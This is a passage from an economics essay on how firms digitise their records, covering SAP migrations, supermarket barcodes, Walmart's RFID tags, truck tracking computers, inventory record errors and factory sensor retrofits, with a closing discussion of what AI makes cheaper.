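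Firms that installed only the core modules, for manufacturing, finance and information systems, were no more productive than firms without SAP. Firms that also installed the human resources module were about 8% more productive. Hitt and colleagues suggest that these firms may also have been investing in modern ways of managing staff. If so, the results fit Bresnahan's view that the records were worth most to firms that also changed how people worked.

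Some installations went much worse than the average. Hershey, the chocolate maker, finished its new system three months late and partly blamed the delay for missing its expected earnings by 10%. FoxMeyer, a company worth $7 billion, planned to spend $65 million on SAP. It went bankrupt and claimed in court that the software was one of the causes. Hitt and colleagues, who report both cases, don't say whether bad data contributed to either. They also cite an estimate that at least 90% of ERP projects finished late or over budget.

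### Why it took decades to spread

According to Hitt and colleagues, more than 60% of multinational firms had installed ERP by around 2000. That was roughly 25 years after manufacturers began using MRP. A single ERP installation took less than two years on average, and thousands of firms could have installed their systems at the same time, so the length of each project explains little of the delay. More of it must come from firms starting late and from the time vendors took to develop the software.

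Firms are now moving to a new generation of ERP in a similar way. SAP released its current system, S/4HANA, in 2015 and will end standard support for the previous one, ECC, in December 2027. *SAP 跪求客户搬家* ("SAP begs its customers to move"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that only 39% of about 35,000 customers had moved by the end of 2024. A migration costs a medium-sized company at least several million dollars and can cost a large multinational as much as $1 billion.

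A more recent survey, SAPinsider's *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (2026), found that 34% of respondents had completed the move. The sample was small, with 296 people, 60% of them in North America (Holland, 2026, *SAP ERP Migration and Transformation 2026*). Some of those who had "completed" the move may still have had other systems to migrate.

Many firms have good reasons to wait. Their old systems work after 15 years or more of adjustments, and Huxiu notes that other companies offer to maintain them until 2040 for less than half of SAP's price. In a June 2025 poll by the research firm Gartner, reported in ITdaily's *Six out of ten SAP migrations exceed budget and deadline*, four in ten ECC customers wanted to stay on ECC.

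Migrations are no faster than the installations of the 1990s, although the records are already digital. SAPinsider puts the time for a migration at 18 to 36 months, while the earlier installations took 21 months on average. Computers became much cheaper and faster between the two periods, so computing power probably did not limit the pace of these projects. The comparison is rough, because a company with 20 years of custom software has more to move than one installing its first system.

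Delays are also about as common as before. *Only 15% of SAP Migrations Are on Time and on Budget* (Jones and Cadigan, 2026) reports that 58% of the migrations studied by ISG, a technology research firm, were both late and over budget, and another 27% were one or the other. Natuvion (2026) similarly found, in a survey of more than 1,100 executives and IT specialists, that one migration in four goes according to plan. Natuvion sells data migration services, so it benefits if migrations seem difficult.

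Poor data quality causes some of the delay, but none of these sources measures how much. E3 Magazine's *S/4* (2025) lists it and complicated processes among the main obstacles in a survey of SAP users. According to Jones and Cadigan, many firms put off cleaning their data and standardising their processes to minimise disruption, which leads to rework and delays later. Jones and Cadigan put most of the blame on poor governance, such as unclear rules about who decides what.

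### Whether AI shortens the work

SAP (2026) planned to release AI assistants from the third quarter of 2026 that analyse a customer's existing systems, improve data quality, find and fix custom code, and automate testing. It also offers a tool from the software company Palantir for moving data. SAP says its new tools can reduce the effort of a migration by more than 35%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. ISG's figures on delays can't be used to check the claim, because they were published before the assistants were due out.

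A 35% cut in time would shorten an 18-month migration to about 12 months and a 36-month migration to about 23. But a cut in effort may save less time, because firms would still have to agree on new processes and train staff.

More firms might also clean their old data before carrying it over if AI made this cheaper by doing most of the work. ITdaily reports that 34% of firms carry over their old data, processes and code, while 18% start afresh and about half do something in between. AI can already do some of the cleaning from the records alone, such as spotting that two entries refer to the same supplier. But if the trolley firm's old system lists 150 brackets and the shelf holds 90, an AI system that sees only the records may well copy the wrong number into the new system.

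## Tracking goods and trucks: barcodes, radio tags and on-board computers

The trolley firm's records were wrong because somebody took 60 brackets without writing it down. Stores and trucking companies have the same problem on a much larger scale, and since the 1970s they have bought technologies that record movements with little or no writing. Barcodes record what customers buy, radio tags record where goods are, and on-board computers record where trucks are. Each technology spread gradually, so researchers could compare places with it to similar places still without it.

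### Barcodes in supermarkets

A barcode is a printed number that identifies a manufacturer and one of its products. When a cashier scans it, the store's computer looks up the price and records a sale. A supermarket in Troy, Ohio, made the first scan in June 1974. Manufacturers paid to register for a code and print it on their packaging, and stores paid for the scanners and computers.

Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, found that scanners raised stores' sales per dollar of payroll by about 4.5%. Basker matched a trade association's list of scanner installations to the US retail censuses of 1972, 1977 and 1982. The study included only stores that installed scanners by the end of 1984, and compared the earlier adopters with those that installed them in 1983 and 1984. A comparison with all other stores would have exaggerated the benefit, because the early adopters were larger and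 already more productive. Stores showed no unusual gain just before installing scanners, which makes it less likely that better management explains the result.

The whole gain came from a smaller payroll. It was worth about $36,500 a year to the average store in 1982 dollars, while a scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000. At that rate, the system would take more than eight years to pay for itself, even ignoring maintenance costs, and some stores were upgrading their scanners well before then. The gain was only about 2.2% in the first year, perhaps because managers were busy with the installation and cashiers were still learning. Basker concludes that the early scanners probably lost money.

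One reason was that many products had no barcode yet, so cashiers still entered them by hand. Packaged groceries got barcodes first, and a store that made half its sales from them gained 1.4% from scanning, compared with 5.7% for a store that made 70% of its sales from them. Basker roughly estimates that one more barcoded product was worth $28 a year to a store with scanners. A soup maker that put a barcode on one product sold in 1,000 such stores would have saved the stores a total of $28,000 a year and received none of it directly.

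Barcodes and scanners have what economists call a network effect. Scanners are worth more when more products have barcodes, and barcodes are worth more when more stores have scanners, so each side has a reason to wait for the other. Basker and Simcoe (2017), in *Upstream, Downstream*, found signs of this effect in registration records. In a typical year, 0.34% of the manufacturers without a barcode registered for one. The rate was 0.82% where the share of rivals that had already registered was one standard deviation higher. Registrations by manufacturers in the same area made much less difference, which suggests that firms were responding to the stores they sold through rather than copying their neighbors. Food stores were about 22% more likely to install scanners in a given year if their suppliers' use of barcodes was one standard deviation higher.

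Despite these effects, manufacturers did not wait long to register. By July 1976, 4,412 had done so, and there were 78 scanner installations. Registration cost between a couple of hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, depending on the firm's size. A 1973 rule on nutrition labels was also making many food companies redesign their packaging anyway. By 1980 more than 90% of grocery products carried barcodes.

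This supports Basker's view that the low return on scanners held stores back more than the difficulty of coordinating with suppliers did. The two explanations overlap, since more barcodes would have made the first scanners more profitable. But among stores that installed scanners by 1984, suppliers' use of barcodes had little effect on when they did so. Basker and Simcoe estimate that it raised the yearly rate of installation by only 3.5%.

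About a third of American supermarkets had scanners within ten years of the first scan. Makers of clothing, furniture and electronics mostly registered for barcodes later, when large retailers pressed them to. Kmart began requiring a barcode on every item of clothing in 1983, and Walmart did so in 1987.

The biggest benefits took longer still. In a summary of their work, Basker and Simcoe date most of the productivity gains from large retail chains to the 1990s and early 2000s. By then retailers were using their sales records to manage stock and send orders to suppliers automatically. The first buyers of scanners wanted faster checkouts and did not expect to use the data to manage stock, so a store that estimated its return in 1975 would have left out what later became the main reason to own a scanner.

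### Walmart and the radio tag

Someone has to point a scanner at each barcode. A radio tag, or RFID (radio-frequency identification) tag, is a chip with an antenna. The cheap kind has no battery, so radio waves from a reader power the chip, which sends back its ID number. One reader can identify hundreds of tags a second, including tags inside boxes.

In June 2003 Walmart told its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on the cases and pallets they sent to its distribution centres. It wanted all its suppliers to follow by 2006 (O'Connor, 2014, *Can RFID save brick and mortar retailers after all*). Tag readers would record each case at warehouse doors, along conveyor belts, in the back rooms of stores and finally at the machine that crushes empty boxes.

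Walmart used these data to restock shelves. If till records showed that most of the shampoo on a shelf had sold and the readers showed another case in the back room, the computer put shampoo on a list for staff to fetch. Walmart commissioned a trial of the system, which Hardgrave, Waller and Miller (2005) describe in *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* Every day for 29 weeks, contractors scanned every empty space on the shelves in 12 stores that had readers and 12 that did not. Among tagged products, empty spaces fell by 26% in the stores with readers and by 5% in the others, so Hardgrave and colleagues credit the tags with a reduction of about 21%.

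The main comparison covers only seven pairs of stores, because five of the stores with readers stopped receiving tagged goods partway through. The stores with readers also had more empty shelves at the start, so they had more room to improve. However, untagged products in those stores improved no faster than products in the comparison stores, which is good evidence that the tags made the difference.

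### Who paid for the tags

The suppliers had to buy the tags, and most had little use for the data. *The Cost of Wal-Mart's RFID Edict* (Collins, 2003) reports an estimate by AMR Research, a consultancy, that a typical supplier shipping 50 million cases a year would spend $13 million to $23 million. More than half of that was for integrating systems and upgrading software. AMR also found that most suppliers' stock records were already as much as 99.9% accurate. A supplier keeps a limited range of goods in its own warehouse, where no customers move them.

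In 2004 Forrester, another research firm, estimated a lower total cost of about $9 million to set up and run the system for a year, and attributed more than 80% of it to tags. The two firms probably assumed different tag prices. Forrester advised suppliers to assume at least 40 cents a tag. AMR allowed $5 million to $10 million for tags and readers together, which is at most 20 cents a case if every case carries a tag.

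A rough calculation shows why suppliers objected. Hardgrave and colleagues cite estimates that empty shelves cost suppliers about 2.6% of their sales and retailers about 3.4%. Suppose a supplier sells $200 million of goods a year through Walmart. Empty shelves cost it $5.2 million in sales, and tags that prevent 21% of this loss bring back about $1.1 million. Only part of that is profit, and the supplier has spent $9 million to get it. Walmart gains about $1.4 million in sales on the same goods, and similar amounts on every other supplier's goods, without buying any tags. (It did have to buy readers. Packaging World's *RFID costs to packagers estimated* gives the consultancy A.T. Kearney's figure of about $400,000 for each distribution centre.)

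The same problem can arise whenever one firm pays to capture data that another firm uses. Let *c* be the cost of a tag, *b<sub>s</sub>* its value to the supplier and *b<sub>r</sub>* its value to the retailer. Tagging makes the two firms better off overall if

$$b_s+b_r>c$$

but a supplier that pays the full cost will choose to do it only if *b<sub>s</sub>* alone is greater than *c*. Say a tag is worth 2 cents to the supplier and 10 cents to the retailer. If it costs 8 cents, the supplier will refuse a tag that is worth having, unless the retailer insists or pays a higher price for the goods. If it costs 40 cents, it is a waste of money for the two firms together, but a powerful retailer may still insist on it, because the retailer gets 10 cents of value for nothing. Walmart's demand in 2003 looks more like the 40-cent case, at least for cheap groceries.

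With barcodes, too, manufacturers had to pay for labelling, while the system's designers expected retailers to get most of the benefit. But a manufacturer paid for its registration and new label only once, and could then print the code on every package for almost nothing. With radio tags, the supplier had to pay for a tag on every case it shipped.

Radio tags also failed to work much of the time. IndustryWeek's *Wal-Mart's Big Gamble* explains that metal reflects the radio waves, liquid absorbs them, and tags in the middle of a pallet are hard to read. Chopra and Sodhi (2006), in *RFID*, cite field trials in which readers detected 78% of pallets with one tag and 95% of pallets with two. These figures are consistent with each tag failing independently 22% of the time, since both would then fail on about 5% of pallets. On the same assumption, a third tag would raise detection to 99%, at three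 times the price of one tag. A supplier whose records were already 99.9% accurate would therefore be paying for less accurate data than it already had.

Radio tags got cheaper, but in 2005 they still cost well above the 5 cents that promoters had promised. InformationWeek's *RFID Kick-Start 2* gives early prices of 35 to 70 cents, and Chopra and Sodhi give 15 to 20 cents for 2005. O'Connor writes that Walmart had changed course by 2007, with many suppliers complaining of high costs and meager benefits.

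Some suppliers also complained that Walmart was not acting on the data, and that cases sat in back rooms while shelves ran low, according to RFID Journal's *Walmart Tries RFID Again* (2022). Cheaper tags could not have solved this problem. Procter & Gamble stopped tagging soon after the financial crisis of late 2008 because Walmart was not using the data to put promotional displays out on time. Staff had acted on the lists in the trial, but Walmart apparently found it harder to get the same result across the whole company.

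### Why tags worked for clothes

Walmart began tagging individual pairs of jeans and men's basics in 2010 but stopped a few years later, after a patent company sued it. Other retailers continued. *Measuring the Impact of RFID in Retailing* (Beck, 2018) covers ten that tagged single items, including Adidas, Marks & Spencer and Decathlon. All ten reported that the tags had paid for themselves, with sales rising by 1.5% to 5.5%, according to RFID Journal's *Sales Are Up and Overstocking Is Down, Study Reports* (2018). Their stock records became 93% to 99% accurate, and six of the ten were able to hold 2% to 13% less stock, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *New research measures impact of RFID in retail*. The average retailer might do less well, since all ten had kept using tags. One of the study's sponsors was GS1 UK, part of the organisation that sets standards for barcodes and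 tags.

Radio tags had failed in groceries but succeeded with jeans, where they were more useful. A 15-cent tag adds 0.5% to the cost of a $30 pair of jeans and 0.6% to the cost of a case of 24 tins that sell for a dollar each, so the price of the tag does not explain the difference. A store has to keep track of every size and colour of jeans, customers carry them around and leave them in the wrong place, and one missing size can lose a sale. The tag on a case of tins can't be used to count the tins once someone has opened the case.

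Many clothing retailers, including Adidas and Decathlon, also sell mostly their own brands, so the company that pays for the tags is the one that gets the better stock records.

Chopra and Sodhi had expected radio tags on cases to give the best return. They thought tags on single items might be justified for clothing and other valuable goods, but warned that enough readers to cover every shelf could cost more than the rest of the store. Retailers avoided that cost by giving staff handheld readers, which count the jeans on both sides of an aisle as someone walks down it.

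Walmart finished putting radio tags on all its clothing in 2020. In January 2022 it told suppliers of home goods and electronics to tag every item by September. *Walmart Spearheads RFID, Again* (NH, 2022) reports this requirement and attributes it to cheaper technology and the growth of online orders that staff pick from store shelves. An inventory error that once would only have left a shelf empty now also leads the website to sell something the store does not have.

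Suppliers are paying again, but they may get more in return than they did in 2003. *Empirical Study of RFID in Supply Chain* (2021) collected more than 60 possible uses of tags on individual garments and concluded that manufacturers could benefit too, partly because fuller shelves sell more of their goods. Tags can also reveal packing mistakes. RFID Journal's *Retail Item-level RFID* estimates that 2% to 10% of clothing cartons have the wrong contents. These benefits are only potential, and neither figure shows what a typical supplier earns from its tags.

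### Computers in trucks

Trucking companies that bought on-board computers got the benefit themselves. A truck makes money only when it is carrying something, and the dispatcher who assigns loads has to guess when and where each truck will be free. Until the 1990s, long-distance drivers stopped every three or four hours to phone in. Two kinds of on-board computer began to spread in the late 1980s. Trip recorders logged speed, braking and engine faults, and the dispatcher could read the log once the truck was back at its base. Tracking systems logged the same data and also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher, who could send messages back.

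Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* used US government surveys of about 36,000 trucks in 1992 and 23,000 in 1997. In 1997, trucks with tracking systems drove 12.7% more loaded miles, for the same time in use, than similar trucks with no on-board computer, or about 8,200 extra loaded miles a year. About a quarter of all trucks had such a system, so Hubbard estimated the gain for the whole industry at 3.3%, worth about $16 billion a year.

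The surveys covered different trucks each time, so Hubbard could not follow one truck before and after it got a computer. Companies that bought tracking systems might simply have been better at finding loads. The trip recorders help to rule this out, because trucks with only a recorder did no better than trucks without a computer, once Hubbard allowed for how often the trucks were in use. Since recorders and tracking systems collected the same information about drivers and engines, most of the gain seems to have come from the dispatcher knowing where the truck was in time to act on it.

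Hubbard found no measurable gain for 1992, four or five years after the computers came on the market. Many companies were still using the tracking system in place of the telephone. By 1997 they had software that showed trucks on a map, and dispatchers had learned to plan with it. From 1992 to 1997, the share of trucks with tracking grew from 11% to 25%.

The most popular system cost $100 a month to lease, including messages, when running a truck cost about $12,000 a month. At that rate, a 12.7% gain would be worth about $1,500 a month. Yet three-quarters of trucks still had no tracking system, partly because the gain depended on the type of work. The table gives Hubbard's results for trucks that usually worked more than 50 miles from base. "Own fleet" means a company carrying goods in its own trucks, "contract" means a carrier working under longer-term agreements, and "open hire" means a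 carrier taking loads from any customer.

| Long-distance work | Share of all trucks | Trucks with tracking | Gain for those trucks | Share of industry's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hire, standard trailer | 16% | 34% | 23% | 36% |
| Own fleet, standard trailer | 15% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Contract, standard trailer | 14% | 44% | 10% | 17% |
| Open hire, special trailer | 9% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
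| Own fleet, special trailer | 18% | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Contract, special trailer | 9% | 29% | None | None |

Trucks on open hire with standard trailers gained most because they can carry almost any load, and a dispatcher who knows where they are can look for one nearby. A milk tanker on a fixed route does not have that choice. Contract carriers with standard trailers had the most tracking systems but a fairly small gain in loaded miles, so they probably had another reason to buy them. Hubbard suggests that customers valued being able to follow their deliveries.

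On-board computers also changed who owned the trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that better monitoring of drivers led companies to carry more goods in their own fleets, particularly where drivers also had to unload and sort them. Live tracking instead moved work towards for-hire carriers, which are better at finding loads for the return trip. So some of the data's benefit may have come only after companies reorganised around it.

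### How quickly stock records go wrong

A truck's location updates automatically. A store's stock record starts with a count, and the computer then adds deliveries and subtracts sales. The record misses other changes, such as theft, breakages and food that staff throw away. If a customer buys three flavours of yoghurt and the cashier scans the strawberry one three times, the stock records for all three flavours are wrong.

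DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one American retailer and found that 65% of the records did not match what was in the store. Manufacturers that used material requirements planning (MRP) were aiming for an error rate of 5%. Differences between product categories accounted for 26% of the variation in errors and differences between stores for less than 3%, which suggests that a few careless managers were not the main cause.

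Nearly two decades later, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2026), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared records with full counts in 11 stores of a large supermarket chain in Britain, covering about 24,000 products. Again, 65% of the records were wrong. The typical error was only three or four units. The computer showed more stock than the store had in 39% of records and less in 25%. Errors were larger for perishable food and for products that the store held in greater quantities or restocked more often.

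On average, about 150 days had passed since the previous count. If every record was right after that count and errors then appeared at a steady rate, half the records would have been wrong after roughly 100 days. To keep 95% of its records right, a store would have to count everything about once a week.

To measure how much the errors reduced sales, Rekik and colleagues had one store count all its stock and correct its records while a similar store did not. Over the next two months, sales at the store that counted were about 11% higher than the comparison implied they would have been without the count. The entire gain came from products whose recorded stock had been too high. If the record shows six packs of butter when the shelf is empty, the software doesn't reorder. With no butter to sell, the record stays at six, and the shelf can stay empty until someone checks it. Correcting records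 that were too low made no difference to sales, though it should reduce unnecessary orders.

The 11% figure is weakly supported because it comes from a single pair of stores, which the retailer chose. The statistical tests count more than 5,000 products as separate evidence, but all of them were sold in those two stores, so anything else that helped one store in those months, such as roadworks near the other, would look like an effect of the count. *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%*, from ECR Retail Loss, the industry group that commissioned the work, mentions an earlier study of eight retailers that put the potential gain at 4% to 8%. DeHoratius and Raman estimated from a simulation that stores lost about 1% of sales to products the software had wrongly stopped ordering, and thought the true loss was probably higher.

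How often a store should count its stock depends partly on which of these estimates is right. For a store that sells £100,000 of goods a week and makes 25p of gross profit per pound, an extra 11% of sales over two months would bring in about £24,000 of profit, 4% about £9,000 and 1% about £2,000. Rekik and colleagues did not know what the count cost, but counting a whole supermarket at closing time takes a large team, and might well lose money if the sales gain is at the low end of this range.

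Software could save some of that labour by selecting what to count, as at the trolley firm. Rekik and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model flagged products that had suspiciously gone several days without a sale. Staff checked eight such products, and sales rose. The method would work poorly for products that normally sell only once a week.

Radio tags make counting stock cheaper, but they do not stop records from going wrong. ECR Retail Loss' *Utilising RFID in Retailing* reports that most retailers in a later study still used the tags mainly to count stock with a handheld reader. Until recently, radio tags did not work on much of the food where errors are most common, because cold and moisture interfered with them. In October 2025, Walmart and the label maker Avery Dennison announced tags designed to work on meat, bakery and deli products (Walmart, 2025). Even if these work as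 well as the tags on jeans, the store or its supplier will need a new one for every item, such as a pack of mince, that sells for a few dollars and lasts a few days.

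## Factory machines: sensors, scattered data and the work of joining it

A factory press stays in one place for decades, so a single sensor can monitor it for years, whereas every pack of mince needs its own tag. The industrial internet of things (IoT) consists of networked sensors and machines that report their condition from factories and other worksites. Manufacturing is projected to have 200.5 million such devices by 2030, up from 103 million in 2022, or just under 9% growth a year, according to Smart Industry's *‘Digital retrofitting’ of plant machines offers course through Industry 4.0* (2025). Much of the equipment they would connect is old. An industry study cited by IndustryWeek found that more than 70% of manufacturing equipment in North America was over 20 years old. The review *The Internet of Things for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) reports that many small firms depend on old machines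 that are in full use but cannot transmit data about what they are doing.

### One signal from a hand press

*A Systems Approach to Digitalizing a Traditional Manufacturing SME* (Kamble, Clegg and colleagues, 2024) describes connecting a hand press that forms metal pins at Protaform Springs & Pressings, a small British manufacturer. The researchers mounted a metal detector under the hole that holds the pin, because elsewhere it might have counted other metal parts. When an operator inserts a pin, the detector's voltage changes. A small circuit board turns the change into a count, adds the time and sends both over Wi-Fi to a database on the firm's own server. A dashboard then shows the production manager hourly output and downtime.

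The parts cost £93, including £50 for the detector and £4 for the circuit board. Development and staff time cost £10,400, more than 100 times as much. Kamble and colleagues note that the total was still below vendors' prices for commercial monitoring systems, which ranged from £13,400 to £216,000 over five years. But those prices were for a firm with 48 machines, and the project connected only one. The same parts for all 48 would cost about £4,500, bringing the total to about £14,900 even if connecting the other 47 took no staff time. The cheapest vendor would therefore have cost less, at about £56 per machine per year, though the most expensive would have charged £900.

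Retrofits can be cheap elsewhere too. IndustryWeek describes a metal components manufacturer that put wireless vibration sensors on machine tools from the 1990s for less than $500 each and used them to spot worn bearings early.

Storing the data costs very little in a case like this. If each of 48 presses made a pin a minute, they would add about six million rows a year, which an ordinary database can handle. But a vibration sensor may take thousands of readings a second, so firms often keep only summaries. They then can't go back to the original signal when they discover a new kind of fault.

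The detector in the Protaform system runs on a battery, and when the battery dies the press appears idle. The same thing happens if the Wi-Fi drops and the board does not save its counts. Kamble and colleagues also worry about how long the board will last and the lack of documentation for repairing it. Connecting a second sensor to the same board would mean redesigning the database.

Interpreting the counts takes more thought than collecting them. Outside scheduled breaks, the system records downtime whenever more than two minutes pass between pins. But for some parts, the operator has to walk to the quality department to have a pin measured, and the system would count the walk as downtime. Kamble and colleagues suggest adding a button for the operator to press before a quality check. The automatic record would then depend on operators remembering to press it, much as the trolley firm's stock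 records depended on people writing down what they took.

The counts also don't show whether the pins were good. To build a model that predicts bad pins, the firm would need to match each pin to its inspection result, and preferably to the batch of metal it came from. If pins from two presses fall into the same bin, no software can work out afterwards which press made a bad one. The firm would have to use separate bins or mark each pin before it could match bad pins to the sensor data from the press that made them.

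Before anyone installed a sensor, the researchers watched the four pin-forming machines and timed the operators with a stopwatch. This may have produced the project's most useful finding, which was that the machines shared two sets of pneumatic controls, so only two could run at once and orders waited while staff moved the controls across. A sensor on each machine would have recorded the idle time without revealing the cause.

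### Getting data out of machines that already have it

Many machines contain a controller, a small computer that runs the machine and already holds readings such as temperature and pressure. Older controllers often communicate through Modbus, a protocol that supplies plain numbers from numbered slots. If slot 12 contains 1845, an engineer needs the manual, or someone who knows the machine, to tell whether that means 184.5°C or 18.45 bar. A device called a gateway collects these numbers and passes them on in a format that modern databases accept.

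*A Modular Event-Driven Software Architecture for Open-Source Industrial IoT Edge Gateways* (2026) explains that commercial gateways often need a lot of manual configuration. It presents free software that does the same job on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The paper reports that the software substantially reduced integration time in a preliminary trial.

The code itself can be short. *A Model-Based Framework for Developing DTs in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes connecting a demonstration machine to a digital twin, a software model that tracks what the real machine is doing. The connection took 168 lines of code and the twin took 3,903, so the paper puts the connection at 4.3% of the overall effort. This is close to a best case, because the machine came from a construction-kit factory and already had a working control program. Counting lines of code also leaves out the time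 an engineer at an old plant spends finding out what each signal means.

A gateway also brings continuing costs. *Zero Trust in the Context of IoT* (2026), a review of security methods, warns that gateways on old devices give attackers another way in, use more energy and complicate maintenance. Someone also has to physically modify each device to fit a gateway.

### Permission and cleaning

Even when a machine can send its readings, someone has to give permission to share them. Someone who worked at the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017 wrote in 2024 that vendors can find it easier to sell a large company a multi-million-dollar product than to get the data they need to make it work.

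Some reasons concern security. Chip makers fear industrial espionage and may keep whole plants disconnected from the internet. One company required would-be vendors to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it agreed to buy anything. Departments in large companies may have contradictory security rules. Other reasons are personal or political. Employees worry that the new software will replace them or make their work look bad, rival departments don't want to share, and busy people put off helping.

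Palantir dealt with this by placing staff at customers' sites to set up the software, teach people to use it and negotiate for data. The former employee estimated that at least a third of its staff worked on site. Good data did not guarantee results. At one customer, about ten data scientists calculated a risk score for another department, but its head distrusted statistics and discarded the score.

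A former production engineer at Toyota says that each new model came in five or six new colours, and that the same paint could look slightly different on plastic bumpers and metal panels. Engineers adjusted the pigments and repainted test parts until the colours matched. The results stayed in reports, emails and people's memories, so engineers repeated much of the work at the next launch. Each launch had its own budget, which didn't pay for records that would only help a later launch. Walmart's suppliers objected to radio tags for a similar reason, but at Toyota both the cost and the benefit fell within one company.

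Once a firm has the data in one place, someone has to clean it. Much of this is routine, such as putting dates into the same format, but the harder decisions require knowledge of the physical machine. Suppose two columns contain identical temperatures. They may be copies of one sensor's readings, in which case the firm can delete one. Or they may come from two sensors that agreed only because a setting that makes their readings differ was switched off that day. The file looks the same in both cases, but someone at the machine could warm a sensor by hand and see whether one column changes or both.

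The former Palantir employee thought that the work of negotiating and cleaning grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data a firm wants to combine. It could grow faster where there are no common standards. Ten machines with different clocks and part numbers form 45 pairs that might need reconciling, but if the firm adopts a standard clock and parts list, it needs only ten matches, one for each machine.

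This account describes one person's experience and includes no measurements of how long each part of the work took. It may also make data integration look harder than it usually is, since companies whose data are already well organized have less reason to hire Palantir.

### What AI has made cheaper

The account reports that in 2024, getting a chatbot to reformat a file took longer than writing a script by hand. That point is now out of date, because AI agents write such scripts themselves, run them and correct their own mistakes. An agent with the machine's manual could write something like the 168 lines of connecting code in minutes. AI can also read scanned forms, which would help companies like the aerospace manufacturer that kept its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten pages. For an old machine with a dial gauge, a firm can point a camera at the dial instead of wiring in a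 sensor.

AI systems can read forms cheaply, but they still make some errors. If a system misreads one field in 200, about 10% of forms with 20 fields will contain a mistake. That accuracy would be good enough to look for trends in defects, but perhaps not to decide whether a particular aircraft part is safe. The firm can have people check the doubtful fields, which is much less work than typing in every form.

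The table separates the work that AI can do from anywhere from the work that still needs someone at the plant.

| Step | What AI can do remotely | What someone still does on site |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a sensor | Choose the parts and plan the wiring | Mount it, power it and check its readings |
| Connecting a controller | Write code from the manual | Run the machine to confirm what each signal means |
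| Using paper records | Read and index the scans | Find the paper and scan it |
| Matching databases | Suggest which fields mean the same thing | Settle cases that depend on the equipment |
| Labelling stoppages | Suggest likely causes | Look at the machine or ask the operator |
| Linking parts to results | Match records by time or serial number | Keep batches apart or mark the parts |

Once AI has sped up the coding and cleaning, getting permission and doing the work on site are likely to become the bottlenecks. AI might make permission easier to get, because a company could run the system on its own computers and give it the same access as an employee, without outside staff seeing the data. However, some companies, such as banks, approve access one project at a time and want a particular person to be accountable. They have a better idea of how much damage one careless employee can do than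 of what an AI agent might do with the same access.

Some machine makers create another obstacle by charging high prices for the software customers need to access their own machines' readings. An AI system that can work out an undocumented protocol would let owners of older machines avoid the charge, although makers can design new machines to prevent this.

### How much firms already have in digital form

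In 2018, the US Census Bureau asked a national sample of firms how much of their information was digital. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, analysed about 573,000 responses, which mostly describe 2017. About 90% of firms that collected any of the listed types of information held at least some of it digitally. The share was much lower for information about production and supplies than for financial information.

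| Type of information | Firms with some of it in digital form | Firms with more than half in digital form |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 84% | 71% |
| Personnel | 72% | 53% |
| Marketing | 61% | 44% |
| Customer feedback | 53% | 39% |
| Production | 46% | 36% |
| Supply chain | 45% | 33% |

These figures include estimates for firms that skipped a question or didn't know the answer. They leave out firms that did not collect the information in any form, so they don't cover facts that nobody writes down, like the bowed steel at the bracket factory. Digital information may also be hard to use. The bracket factory could truthfully have answered that its inspection records were digital, because a clerk scanned them into a folder every Friday.

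Most firms that used machine learning had digitised several types of information and also paid for several cloud services, meaning computing that they rent over the internet. Zolas and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy, in which firms tend to adopt the basic technologies before the advanced ones, but they do not claim that one causes the other. Some overlap is inevitable. If 90% of firms have digital records and 78% use the cloud, about 70% of AI users would have both even if the three things were unrelated. Size also matters, since 5% of the smallest firms used or were testing AI, compared with 62% of firms with at least 10,000 employees. (Some answers may be mistaken. Machine shops reported unusually high use of machine learning, and Zolas and colleagues suspect that the word "machine" confused them.)

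The next year's survey shows a clearer link between AI and cloud computing. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 86% of firms using AI in 2016–2018 also used cloud computing, compared with 34% of all firms. But when asked what had held them back, very few firms in the survey cited data.

| Obstacle to using AI, or using more of it | Firms not using AI | Firms using AI |
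|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 49% | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Technology not mature | 2% | 10% |
| No access to the required data | 1% | 4% |
| Required data not reliable | 0% | 4% |

This is evidence against the claim that data capture is the main bottleneck, but it is weaker than it looks. A firm that has never tried to use AI may not know what data it would need. Firms that had tried it were more likely to complain about data, although they presumably had better records. Some firms that found AI too expensive may also have included the cost of data. Acemoglu and colleagues note that integrating an industrial robot can add up to four times the robot's price, and a manager would probably call that a cost problem. Even so, if missing data had been the main obstacle for most firms, more than 4% of the users should have noticed.

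*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between having records and using AI. In a 2021 Census Bureau survey of American factories, 91% had at least some digital information about activities such as production, maintenance and quality control, but only 23% used any AI. Plant managers most often named cost as the barrier (43%), followed by the lack of a use for AI (28%) and a lack of expertise (12%). The published list of barriers has no separate entry for missing data.

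### Losses first, gains later

The J-curve that researchers looked for after ERP installations, a fall and later rise in measured productivity, can arise partly from accounting. Suppose the bracket factory has 100 workers and assigns five of them to fit sensors and clean records for a year. It makes 5% fewer brackets with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. The five workers are building something valuable, but accountants count their wages as part of the cost of that year's brackets. When the data later help the factory make more brackets, measured productivity rises, but it overstates the improvement because some of the work behind it was done earlier.

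McElheran and colleagues also found signs of disruption. In factories that used more AI, half-finished goods piled up, the number of robots rose and the number of workers fell. In the 2021 survey of about 28,500 factories, those one standard deviation higher on an index of how widely they used AI were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other software. A separate comparison followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and found that productivity fell by about 2% for the same difference in AI use.

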